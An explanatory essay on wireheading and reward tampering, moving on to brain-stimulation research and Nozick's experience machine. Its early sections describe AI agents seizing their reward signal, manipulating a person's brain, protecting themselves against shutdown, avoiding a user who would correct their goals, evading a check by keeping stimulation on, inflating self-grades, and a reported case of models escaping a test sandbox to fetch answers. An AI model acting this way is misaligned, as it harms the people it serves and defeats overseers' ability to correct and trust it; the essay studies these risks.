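Seizing the signal earns more than honest work once 0.3*H* exceeds 10, which happens at a little over 33 steps. In general, if honest work earns *r* a step and the break-in takes *c* steps, the threshold is *c*/(1 − *r*). Making the machine better at its job raises the threshold, to 100 steps at 0.9 a step and 1,000 at 0.99, but only a machine that already earns the maximum has nothing to gain from breaking in. Designers who tested the original machine on twenty-step jobs would see it work honestly, but it would break in if they gave it a hundred-step job.

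The risk of failure also matters. If the break-in succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise the operators switch the machine off, seizing the signal earns *p*(*H* − 10) on average. With *p* at 0.8, the threshold rises to 80 steps. With *p* at 0.7 or below, honest work earns more on average over any number of steps. Good security can therefore remove the incentive, but only while it keeps the chance of a successful break-in low enough. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligent machine might get around such barriers by influencing the people who built them.

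In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove a version of the result without the ten-step penalty. They assume that a machine can always get the maximum reward of 1 through manipulation, and that honest actions yield at most some lower amount. Manipulation is then the better choice in every state, however heavily the machine discounts future reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward-maximising agent to do.

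These arguments apply to machines that plan for reward, and training a machine with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will plan this way. The maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues describe may come to pursue red things instead, and it would then have no reason to take over the reward signal.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but at each step the agent can program it to replace the incoming signals with any others. Hibbard (2013) calls this a precise analogy to the rat experiment in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, since in both cases an action directly increases the reward.

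An agent that receives its reward along with its other observations will program the box to replace the reward with 1, even if it isn't certain that the box exists. If it expects honest work to earn *r* on average, Ring and Orseau show that it will use the box once it thinks the probability that one exists is above 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. For the warehouse machine, with *r* at 0.7, the threshold is about 77 per cent.

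Other goals are vulnerable too. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes will alter its observations so that the goal appears achieved. An agent that gets credit for predicting its observations will feed itself a sequence so regular that it can't guess wrong. But an agent that seeks knowledge will mostly leave the box alone, because it can't learn much about the world from signals it wrote itself.

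Ring and Orseau compare the reward seeker's behaviour to human drug use, but note that the agent, unlike a human addict, doesn't lose its ability to reason or to receive information from the world. They then let the environment alter the agent's code. The agent gets the maximum reward at every step as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. This machine would protect itself, whereas a rat at its lever may neglect everything else, and anyone who might switch the machine off would be a threat to its reward.

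Ring and Orseau argue this for a simplified case, using idealized agents that no real computer could run. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a reward seeker couldn't protect its own hardware, but Ring and Orseau's argument still makes that suggestion less reassuring. Muehlhauser and Helm may be right about a machine with no model of itself, but a machine that learns that something could alter its code has a strong reason to prevent it.

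### A person as the sensor

Suppose a home-care machine's reward is the mood of the woman it looks after, which it reads from her face, voice and brain activity as a number between 0 and 1. If the machine treats her pain, takes her to see friends and mends her roof, the reading averages 0.7. It could instead spend ten steps building a brain stimulator and then hold the reading at 1.0. A neglected person is rarely as miserable as she could be, so the reading might fall only to 0.5 during those ten steps. Stimulation would then earn 5 + (*H* − 10), and it would beat care if the machine planned 17 or more steps ahead. If the reading fell to zero, the sums would be the same as in the warehouse, and stimulation would win only after 33 steps.

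In the warehouse, the parcels affect a detector, which sends the machine a number as its reward. In the home, the woman's circumstances affect her brain, which affects the mood reader, which sends the machine its number. Her brain does part of the detector's job by registering how things are going for her and passing the result on. When the machine stimulates her brain, it takes control of its own reward signal, as the warehouse machine would if it rewired its detector.

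Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways to tamper with reward. An agent can alter the reward function, the program that turns information into a score, or it can feed that program false information. In their example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. If the woman's mood is supposed to indicate how her life is going, stimulating her is like exploiting the GPS bug. But if people's ratings train the reward function, a machine that changes what people approve of alters the function itself.

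The home-care machine could also rig the mood reader and leave the woman's brain alone. This would probably be easier than brain surgery and would earn the same reward of 1.0 a step. A machine whose only goal is reward may therefore be less likely to force happiness on anyone than a machine whose goal is happiness. However, if engineers secure the mood reader but do nothing to protect the woman, her brain becomes the easiest part of the system to tamper with.

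### Judging the future by present goals

The best-known remedy for reward tampering is to have the machine predict what each plan would lead to before it acts, and score the result with its current reward function, regardless of what signal it would receive later. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent maximises the expected sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₜ), where *S*ₜ is the state of the world at a future step *t* and *Θ*ₜ specifies the reward function in force at that step. The remedy replaces *Θ*ₜ with *Θ*ₖ, where *k* is the step at which the agent chooses its plan.

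A warehouse machine that judged the future this way would score each step after seizing the signal by how many parcels it had sorted. It would have sorted none, so seizing the signal would add nothing to its score. Yampolskiy quotes a similar example from Steve Omohundro, in which a chess machine could increase its count of games won without playing. If the machine correctly represents what winning is, it will predict that changing the count wouldn't win it any more games. Hibbard gives the same kind of reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He values his health and his relationship with his wife now, and he predicts that he would stop valuing them as an addict.

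A machine that uses its present goals can still wirehead itself if those goals concern only what it observes. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is useful by its present standards. Ring and Orseau point out that it would still use the delusion box, because doing so doesn't require rewriting anything. So the machine also has to score its best estimate of the state of the world instead of its raw sensor input. Everitt and colleagues argue that a machine with both features would have no incentive to tamper with its reward, given some assumptions about how it works. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they like while cutting them off from reality. Unlike a reward seeker, a machine with goals about the world would not enter it.

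The remedy does much less to prevent the wireheading of people. Suppose the home-care machine has both features, and its present goal is for the woman to feel as much pleasure as possible. Rigging the mood reader no longer scores well, because it wouldn't make her feel anything. But stimulating her brain would give her pleasure, so that plan still scores best after about 33 steps.

This counts as a failure if the designers took pleasure only as a sign that her life was going well, but not if they wanted pleasure itself. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

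Everitt and Hutter cite "make humans happy" as the sort of vague goal that is hard to specify by hand. They propose that the machine should learn its goal from rewards, while a rule forbids any action whose predicted reward conflicts with the machine's beliefs about what is valuable. For example, the rule forbids the chess program to rig its sensor, because the program can be almost certain that a rigged sensor will report a win, while its beliefs about chess make it much less likely that the position on the board is winning. The same rule would forbid the home-care machine to stimulate the woman if the machine thought that artificial pleasure might be worth less than the reading suggests. But if it was certain that only pleasure mattered, there would be no conflict.

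Judging by present goals can also make a bad goal harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues imagine a grid world where an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent visits a user in the grid, the user corrects the function. An ordinary reward seeker changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that uses its present function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. But designers can make the agent plan as if its present function would govern all its future actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. If the mistaken goal were to maximise pleasure, this design choice could determine whether anyone could stop the machine.

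Yampolskiy doubts that even a very intelligent machine would reliably preserve its goals. He argues that even if it could predict the effects of changing its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy, one such decision in a hundred would be wrong. Since the machine would make trillions of decisions a second, he concludes that it would go astray as soon as it started running. This overstates the danger, because hardly any of those decisions would be about changing its goals, and the machine could refuse any change whose effects it didn't understand.

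### What machines have done so far

Machines have been interfering with their own scores for decades. Yampolskiy describes Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules and goals. When Lenat left it running overnight, he often found in the morning that it had shut itself off. Its goals had changed so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. One of its rules also earned a high rating by adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed successful ones. Lenat solved this by separating the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could change.

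In 2016, researchers trained an AI to play a racing game that rewarded it for picking up items along the track. According to The Next Web, it learned to skid in an endless circle, collecting items without finishing the course. This is gaming rather than tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the AI earned its points within the rules of the game.

Africa and Ting tested whether language models would inflate their own grades. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one version of the experiment, the reward was an external score for the answer. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In a third, the model's own grade was the reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

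When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was only about 0.05. With an external score as the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. Self-assigned grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but by only 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can inflate its grades and still do the task.

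The reward accounts for only roughly 0.37 of this inflation, since models whose grades had no effect still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. Africa and Ting also made the signal very easy to seize, because a model only had to write a higher number. Training would tend to reinforce higher grades even if the model didn't recognize them as its reward. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would search for a way to seize a signal it didn't already control.

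A case from July 2026 comes closer to that. Two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test without guardrails escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reportedly to retrieve the solution to one of the test's problems. This would be cheating on the test rather than reward tampering, since copying a solution doesn't alter the scorer. But these models had to find their own way to the servers, far outside their intended task, while the self-grading models only had to write a higher number.

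None of these systems used a person's mood as its reward signal, and none of them altered anybody's brain. Social media may be the closest existing example of people serving as sensors. Everitt and colleagues mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that recommendation algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If this is true, and the algorithms are supposed to provide useful content, they already tamper with their reward through people. That wouldn't mean they make anyone happy, because an algorithm rewarded for likes may do better by making people angry.

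## What direct stimulation does to pleasure

Stimulating the brain of the woman in the home-care example would keep her mood reading at 1.0 only if a brain can stay in intense pleasure for as long as the current runs. People who find this plausible are usually thinking of experiments on rats in the 1950s and on a few patients with electrodes in their brains. Those experiments are much better evidence about craving than about pleasure.

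### Rats at the pedal

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported the original discovery, which came before the lever-pressing. Rats kept returning to the part of a box where they had received a current through the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain.

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) describes a later version of the set-up. Two thin silver wires ran through the rat's skull to a single point in its brain. Pressing a pedal delivered a shock of at most half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get another. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in their way, and at most five times an hour after that. When the wires ended at a rewarding point, rats pressed the pedal at least 200 times in the first hour. The rate varied with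 the location. It was often about 5,000 presses an hour in the back of the hypothalamus, a small region that helps to control hunger and thirst, and it reached 7,000 at one site in the midbrain, or nearly two presses a second.

Olds wondered whether the small box had simply produced a compulsive habit, so he made hungry rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, although they hadn't yet had any current that day. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to get from one lever to the next. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful foot shocks to get brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did to get food.

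*Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) helped establish the most famous version of this experiment, in which hungry rats could work for either food or stimulation during a limited period each day. Some kept choosing stimulation until they starved. The schedule made this outcome more likely. The rats could eat only during the session, so a rat that preferred stimulation for that short time lost a whole day's food.

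One of Olds's rats pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Others kept up their rates in daily sessions for months. But some rats seemed to get enough. One rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it could press for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it could press for all 24 hours.

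All these tests measure how hard a rat will work for the current. Olds called the sites "pleasure centers" in 1956, but in his final publication, in 1977, he left open whether the sites had anything like pleasure in common.

### Patients with a button

Unlike rats, people can describe what the current feels like. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) recounts how physicians at Tulane University in New Orleans stimulated the brains of about 100 patients over three decades, starting in 1950. The psychiatrist Robert Heath led the work, and many of his patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals.

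Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, B-19 had epilepsy and depression, and was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so he may not have been entirely free to refuse. Heath was trying to make him heterosexual, using methods no ethics committee would allow now. He put electrodes in B-19's brain, showed him a pornographic film, and paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with him while instruments in the next room recorded his brain activity.

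B-19 stimulated his own septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour session after Heath gave him a button, and he protested whenever the staff took it away. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, claim that the stimulation produced pleasure and euphoria, citing both B-19's reports and their own observations. But Heath was not a reliable observer. He maintained that B-19 stayed heterosexual afterwards, but The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School’s controversial history of gay conversion therapy* reports that B-19 had sex with both men and women in the following 11 months. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of reading what he wanted into his data.

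In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She could use the stimulator at home, and she found that it also gave her erotic sensations. She came to spend entire days stimulating herself, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back. The stimulation evidently gave her some pleasure, at least at first, but her pleas show that she wasn't simply enjoying it.

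### Wanting without liking

Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, argue that most of the famous electrodes may not have produced much pleasure. They divide reward into learning, "wanting" and "liking", which usually occur together. Wanting makes something attractive and hard to ignore, while liking is the reaction to how pleasant it is once you have it. The quotation marks show that both words refer to measurable reactions, which a person may or may not consciously feel.

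To separate wanting from liking, a scientist needs a measure of liking that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works for a reward, such as its facial reactions to taste. Sweet tastes make newborn babies relax and lick their lips, and make rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick the sides of their mouths. When a rat tastes something bitter, it gapes and shakes its head.

In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein used these reactions to test rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, at the sort of site rats will work to stimulate. The current made the rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but it didn't make them lick more when they tasted sugar, as it should have if it made food tastier. If anything, they gaped and shook their heads, as though the sugar were bitter.

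The same is true of dopamine, a brain chemical that many people still think is the source of pleasure. After researchers destroyed nearly all of the relevant dopamine neurons in rats, leaving dopamine at about 1 per cent of its normal level, the rats reacted to sugar just as before. Raising dopamine makes rats work harder for sugar but doesn't make them react to it with more pleasure. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, enjoy sweet tastes as much as other people do. Some who take high doses of drugs that mimic dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, typically without reporting intense pleasure. Roy Wise, who first proposed that dopamine causes pleasure, had given up the idea by the mid-1990s.

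So a stimulated person might crave the current without enjoying it. A machine that measured happiness by how eagerly someone sought more of something would give its top score to a rat that starved while seeking more stimulation. The machine would fail even by a hedonist's standards, because it could produce craving without pleasure.

Berridge and Kringelbach apply the same reasoning to B-19. Heath never quoted him as saying that the current felt good, and the current made him want more sex rather than replacing it. The missing quotation is weak evidence that he felt no pleasure, since Moan and Heath say he reported pleasure. But their summary isn't strong evidence either, given how Heath worked, so the case settles very little. Berridge and Kringelbach also suggest that a person may mistake strong wanting for pleasure, which is easier to accept on the phenomenal account of pleasure than on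 the attitudinal one.

The evidence for artificial pleasure is better in the hedonic hotspots that Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind. When researchers inject an opioid drug into one of these spots in a rat, the rat's liking reactions to sugar at least double. The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, is only about a cubic millimetre and takes up about a tenth of the structure. Further back in the same structure, the same drug halves the rat's liking reactions but still makes it want to eat. The hotspots also depend on each other, so blocking the opioid signal in one stops the drug from working in another. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, suggests that this fragility may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires.

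To produce pleasure, a machine would therefore have to be precise, but it would have a definite target. It is uncertain how well the findings apply to people, because ethical limits rule out mapping human brains by such invasive methods, and the estimate that a human hotspot measures about a cubic centimetre comes from scaling up the rat's brain. The experiments also mostly amplify the pleasure of something already pleasant. Rats do come to prefer a place where they received the drug, which suggests that the drug is rewarding by itself, but this preference could again reflect wanting rather than pleasure.

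### Implants in patients today

Surgeons use deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease and, experimentally, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Losing Meaning* (2021) describes the equipment: electrodes in the brain, a stimulator in the chest, and a remote control to adjust the current.

Some of these patients show wanting with no sign of liking. Berridge and Kringelbach cite a 2008 report by Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues on people with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, who usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. When the doctors switched it on for one man, he noticed no change, but said he was in Cologne and had never visited the cathedral. He went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed 12 years earlier.

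Other patients clearly do feel something. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* (2013) draws on interviews with 14 people who had electrodes in the same structure. One said it was like suddenly being very much in love, and another went from gloom to thriving within two minutes. Part of this is relief, since several described fear or anxiety lifting, and Berridge and Kringelbach accept that stimulation can relieve distress. But relief doesn't obviously explain a feeling of being in love. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) present a case on video in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, with an electrode in a different region. So stimulation can probably produce real pleasure in some people, at least for a while.

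A good mood caused by stimulation can also turn hostile. When doctors first switched on a woman's electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a structure that helps control movement, she acted as if she were in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Later she went on shopping binges. As the stimulation continued, she grew tense and hostile and came to believe her sons were plotting to take her money.

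In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a German man who had a brain implant for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He felt happier as his doctors tried higher voltages, but at the top of the range the happiness overwhelmed him and he worried that it was too much. He asked to go home on a somewhat lower setting that would still make him happier than treating his illness required, and his doctors refused. His request shows that a person can want artificial happiness and still think there can be too much of it. A machine told to maximise his pleasure would have chosen a higher setting, unless it also took into account his fear of losing control.

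Doctors already use smiles to adjust these devices. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* (2023) explains that mirth or a smile during testing may indicate that a contact on the electrode is well placed. Nobody knows how well this predicts recovery, and about two-thirds of contacts have no notable effect on mood or smiling. The current may also sometimes cause a smile directly, rather than by improving mood. A doctor who adjusted the device to produce the biggest smile could therefore get a smile without happiness, a small-scale version of Bostrom's example of paralysed faces.

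### Whether it would last

Pleasure ordinarily fades, and *The Affective Core of Emotion* (Kringelbach and Berridge, 2017) describes it as a cycle of appetite, consumption and satiation. The pleasure from drugs that act directly on the brain may fade too. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that repeated use may dull the opioid mechanisms behind liking while making the dopamine system more sensitive, so that an addict wants the drug more and enjoys it less. Permanent stimulation might have the same effect.

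Olds's rats that never seemed to tire of pressing for stimulation are poor evidence that pleasure can last. Their electrodes were in the hypothalamus, where Berridge and Valenstein found wanting without liking. With at least some forebrain electrodes, rats lost much of their interest in the stimulation within a day.

People also get used to good fortune, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people from the same areas who hadn't won. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.0 and the others at 3.8. The winners took less pleasure in everyday things such as talking to a friend or eating breakfast. The study was small, and it didn't follow anyone over time, so it couldn't show that the winners' happiness had risen and then fallen. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published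 a much larger study of Swedish lotteries in 2020. They found that people who had won large sums were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the effect on their happiness was smaller. People do adapt, but not completely, and a machine that acted directly on the brain might interfere with that adaptation.

Some people may also start from a much more comfortable baseline. In 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues described a Scottish woman who came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed almost no painkillers after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled it. She had the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires. She was missing a piece of DNA in a stretch the researchers named FAAH-OUT, and she carried a common variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide.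 Her blood contained unusually high levels of anandamide. In rats, injecting anandamide into part of the nucleus accumbens increases liking for sugar.

Her case is good evidence that nature can set someone's baseline for life, without the tolerance that drugs produce, so it interests people who hope to raise everyone's mood genetically. But she is one person with two relevant variants, she forgets things, and her injuries show why pain is useful. She also feels little pain or worry rather than intense pleasure, so her case supports the possibility of lifelong calm much better than that of lifelong bliss. The mild version of forced contentment, in which people are merely untroubled by whatever happens, may be the easiest to achieve biologically.

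### What a machine could measure

A machine that maximised felt pleasure would need some way of detecting it. Lever-pressing measures wanting rather than pleasure, and electrical stimulation may produce a smile without causing pleasure. The two obvious alternatives are to examine the brain and to ask subjects what they feel.

Brain scans offer some hope of measuring pleasure, since food, sex, music and the company of friends all activate similar networks. The best candidate for a measure is activity in a part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. As people eat their fill of one food, its taste becomes less pleasant and activity there falls, even though the food is the same. This is stronger evidence than a response to sugar alone, but it is still a correlation. A patient with massive damage to this region and its neighbours still spoke of "a strong feeling of happiness" at being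 with the people testing him. Children born with almost no cortex smile and giggle when people play with them. If people can feel happy without this region, then happiness can't be the same thing as activity there, and a machine that increased the activity might not give anyone pleasure.

Asking people how they feel can mislead, though it seems more direct. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that two people may rate the same experience differently because one has given birth or had a severe injury and so has a wider range of sensations to compare it with. A machine adding up ratings would treat the gap between their ratings as a difference in feeling. Berridge adds that trying to put a feeling into words can change it, and that a computer program may soon talk convincingly about enjoying a sunset whether or not it feels anything.

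People can also react without feeling anything they can report. In one experiment that Berridge describes, thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and were willing to pay more for it, than those shown angry ones, but neither group's ratings of their own mood changed. A machine that measured only the volunteers' behaviour would have recorded an improvement that they did not report feeling.

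Combining the measures would help, because if someone smiles, asks for more, says she feels wonderful and has the right brain activity, she is probably enjoying herself. But these signs ordinarily go together because enjoyment causes them all, and a machine acting on her brain could produce each of them separately. Scientists check such measures against what people say in fairly normal states. Nobody has tested whether the same readings would mean the same thing in a brain that a machine had kept at its maximum for years.

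Synofzik's patient could compare his settings because his doctors changed the voltage and asked him about it. Doctors could run the same check on anyone under stimulation by turning the current down, waiting, and asking whether she wants it turned back up. Her answer might only express craving, as it might have for Portenoy's patient, but it would at least come from someone who was not under the current. A machine maximising her pleasure reading would have an incentive to avoid this check, because turning the current down would lower the reading.

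## The experience machine and whether pleasure is all that matters

Suppose engineers solved these problems and a machine could keep the woman in the bed in real, undiminished pleasure for forty years and measure that pleasure correctly. Most philosophers would still deny that her life was going as well as hedonists claim. Since the 1970s, they have usually appealed to the American philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, one critic counted 28 scholars who had written that the thought experiment refutes hedonism.

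### Nozick's offer

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can give people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes on her head, while it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While she is inside, she doesn't know she is in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside and look after them. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

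The experience machine is much more appealing than lying in a bed with an electrode. It seems to the user that she has a full and varied life, so monotony isn't a reason to refuse.

Nozick expects people to refuse, and suggests three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is "an indeterminate blob" without traits like courage or kindness. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make. He then imagines other machines that would supply what is missing. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would bring about any result we would have produced ourselves. He thinks we would still object, because these machines would be living our lives for us.

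In 1989 he gave another example, this time without a machine. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, but he never finds out that his friends only pretend to admire his work, his partner has affairs, and his children detest him. Few parents would want this life for their child, however happy it felt.

Nozick also compares two lives that contain the same total happiness. In one, happiness over four stages of life is 2, 4, 6 and 8. In the other, the order is reversed, so both total 20. Most people would prefer the life that gets better. If they are right, a machine that only adds up happiness would miss something important even if nothing but happiness mattered.

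The thought experiment can be written as an argument with three premises, the first two of which follow Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*:

1. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, would choose reality over the machine.
2. The best explanation is that they value reality for its own sake, and not just for the experiences it gives them.
3. The best explanation of that is that reality really is good for them.

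If all three premises are true, hedonism is false, and so is any other theory on which only a person's experiences can make her life better or worse. The third is easy to overlook. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people value wealth, but this doesn't mean that those who don't are mistaken.

Nozick says that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. If he had said instead that the machine is bad for us because it fails to give us what we desire, he would only have replaced hedonism with a desire theory. That theory has its own difficulty with the machine, because some people want to plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that the machine would be good for them. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the usual assumption that the case is a problem for hedonists but not for desire theorists.

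### What people choose

Nozick never tested his prediction. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality.

He also asked them why. About a third of those who refused rejected some part of the story, for instance by doubting that the machine would work as described. Some mentioned responsibilities to others, although Nozick had said to set these aside. Another 9 per cent said it would be depressing to come out every two years, a reason a hedonist could give. Weijers attributed a further 10 per cent of refusals to overactive imagination, because these people called the machine scary or unnatural. That seems unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

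In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along. In his scenario, quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), the staff apologise for connecting the wrong person. The student can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or return to real life. Each of the three groups had 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

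If people cared only about reality, they should be as keen to leave the machine as they are to stay out of it. De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes everyday evidence for this bias. When researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, only about 10 per cent accepted a free swap. In a study of electricity customers, one group had a reliable, expensive service and the other a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the service they already had, and only 6 per cent wanted the other group's.

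The 13 per cent figure, often compared with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine, is poor evidence of bias, because someone who values reality a great deal might still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The 54 per cent figure makes a fairer comparison. It comes from a group of only 24 people, so it could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction, but even then it would be below 84 per cent.

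Status quo bias doesn't explain why that 54 per cent left. They gave up the only life they knew for one they knew nothing about except that it was real. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, about 69 per cent would choose reality without the bias, halfway between 84 and 54. This is a crude estimate, since the two surveys used students in different countries and didn't offer the same amount of pleasure. But it shows how the bias could greatly affect people's answers even if most of them value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as a possible influence. That might also explain why people stay where they are, but not why half of his first group left.

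Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger named Boris. Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked 77 students what would be the best thing for Boris to do for himself, and about 55 per cent chose the machine.

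That is about 40 percentage points more than accepted Nozick's offer. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks the difference into three steps. Rewriting the scenario to remove distractions accounts for 16 points, asking about a stranger rather than oneself for 12, and dividing Boris's past equally between machine and reality for another 12. Only the last step changes the status quo alone, although choosing for a stranger probably weakens status quo bias too.

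Boris would also have far more pleasure in the machine, so someone could recommend it to him while thinking that reality matters too. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) therefore gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. This time 73 (90 per cent) chose reality. Rowland explains both results by suggesting that many people value pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. This also fits De Brigard's results, since many more of his students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

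Rowland's survey has a weakness known as the freebie problem. Suppose a hedonist is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters. If two lives are equally pleasant, she loses nothing by choosing the real one, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is better, so she should choose reality, just as people who reject hedonism would. Rowland also gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good. In their written explanations, however, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that people value reality, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

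Some of what looks like attachment to reality may be attachment to particular people. In 2011 Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students would have lost their existing relationships by leaving the machine. Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they would permanently enter a private machine, and 42 per cent said yes. He asked another 101 to imagine that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be reached. Of these, 68 per cent said they would enter, although they would meet only imitations of the people they had lost. In the first group, people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to say yes, but Weijers warned that he had examined many possible factors without correcting for how many he tested.

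A less drastic device also attracts more people. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that 29 per cent of participants would use an experience machine, but 53 per cent would take an "experience pill" that made them feel much better without cutting them off from reality, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their general functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the experience pill changes the question, because it deprives people of fitting emotions rather than contact with reality. The question does change, but the pill is closer than Nozick's tank to a machine that alters people's moods and leaves their lives otherwise intact. Many people who would be horrified by the tank might accept being made content in this milder way.

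Philosophers could reply that untrained people are bad at thought experiments. Guido Löhr tested this in a 2019 paper and found philosophers only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the machine. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others gave reasons that ignored the rules of the scenario or added something to it, including one philosopher who wrote that his girlfriend would be sad.

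The first premise is therefore true for Nozick's wording, but the clear majority who choose reality can shrink or disappear when the wording changes. The second premise has some support, since many people choose reality even when they have to give up a familiar life. But their refusals also reflect loyalty to other people, distrust of machines and a preference for what they know.

### How hedonists explain the refusal

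A hedonist can accept that people wouldn't plug into the experience machine, but argue that their refusal is a poor guide to what is good for them.

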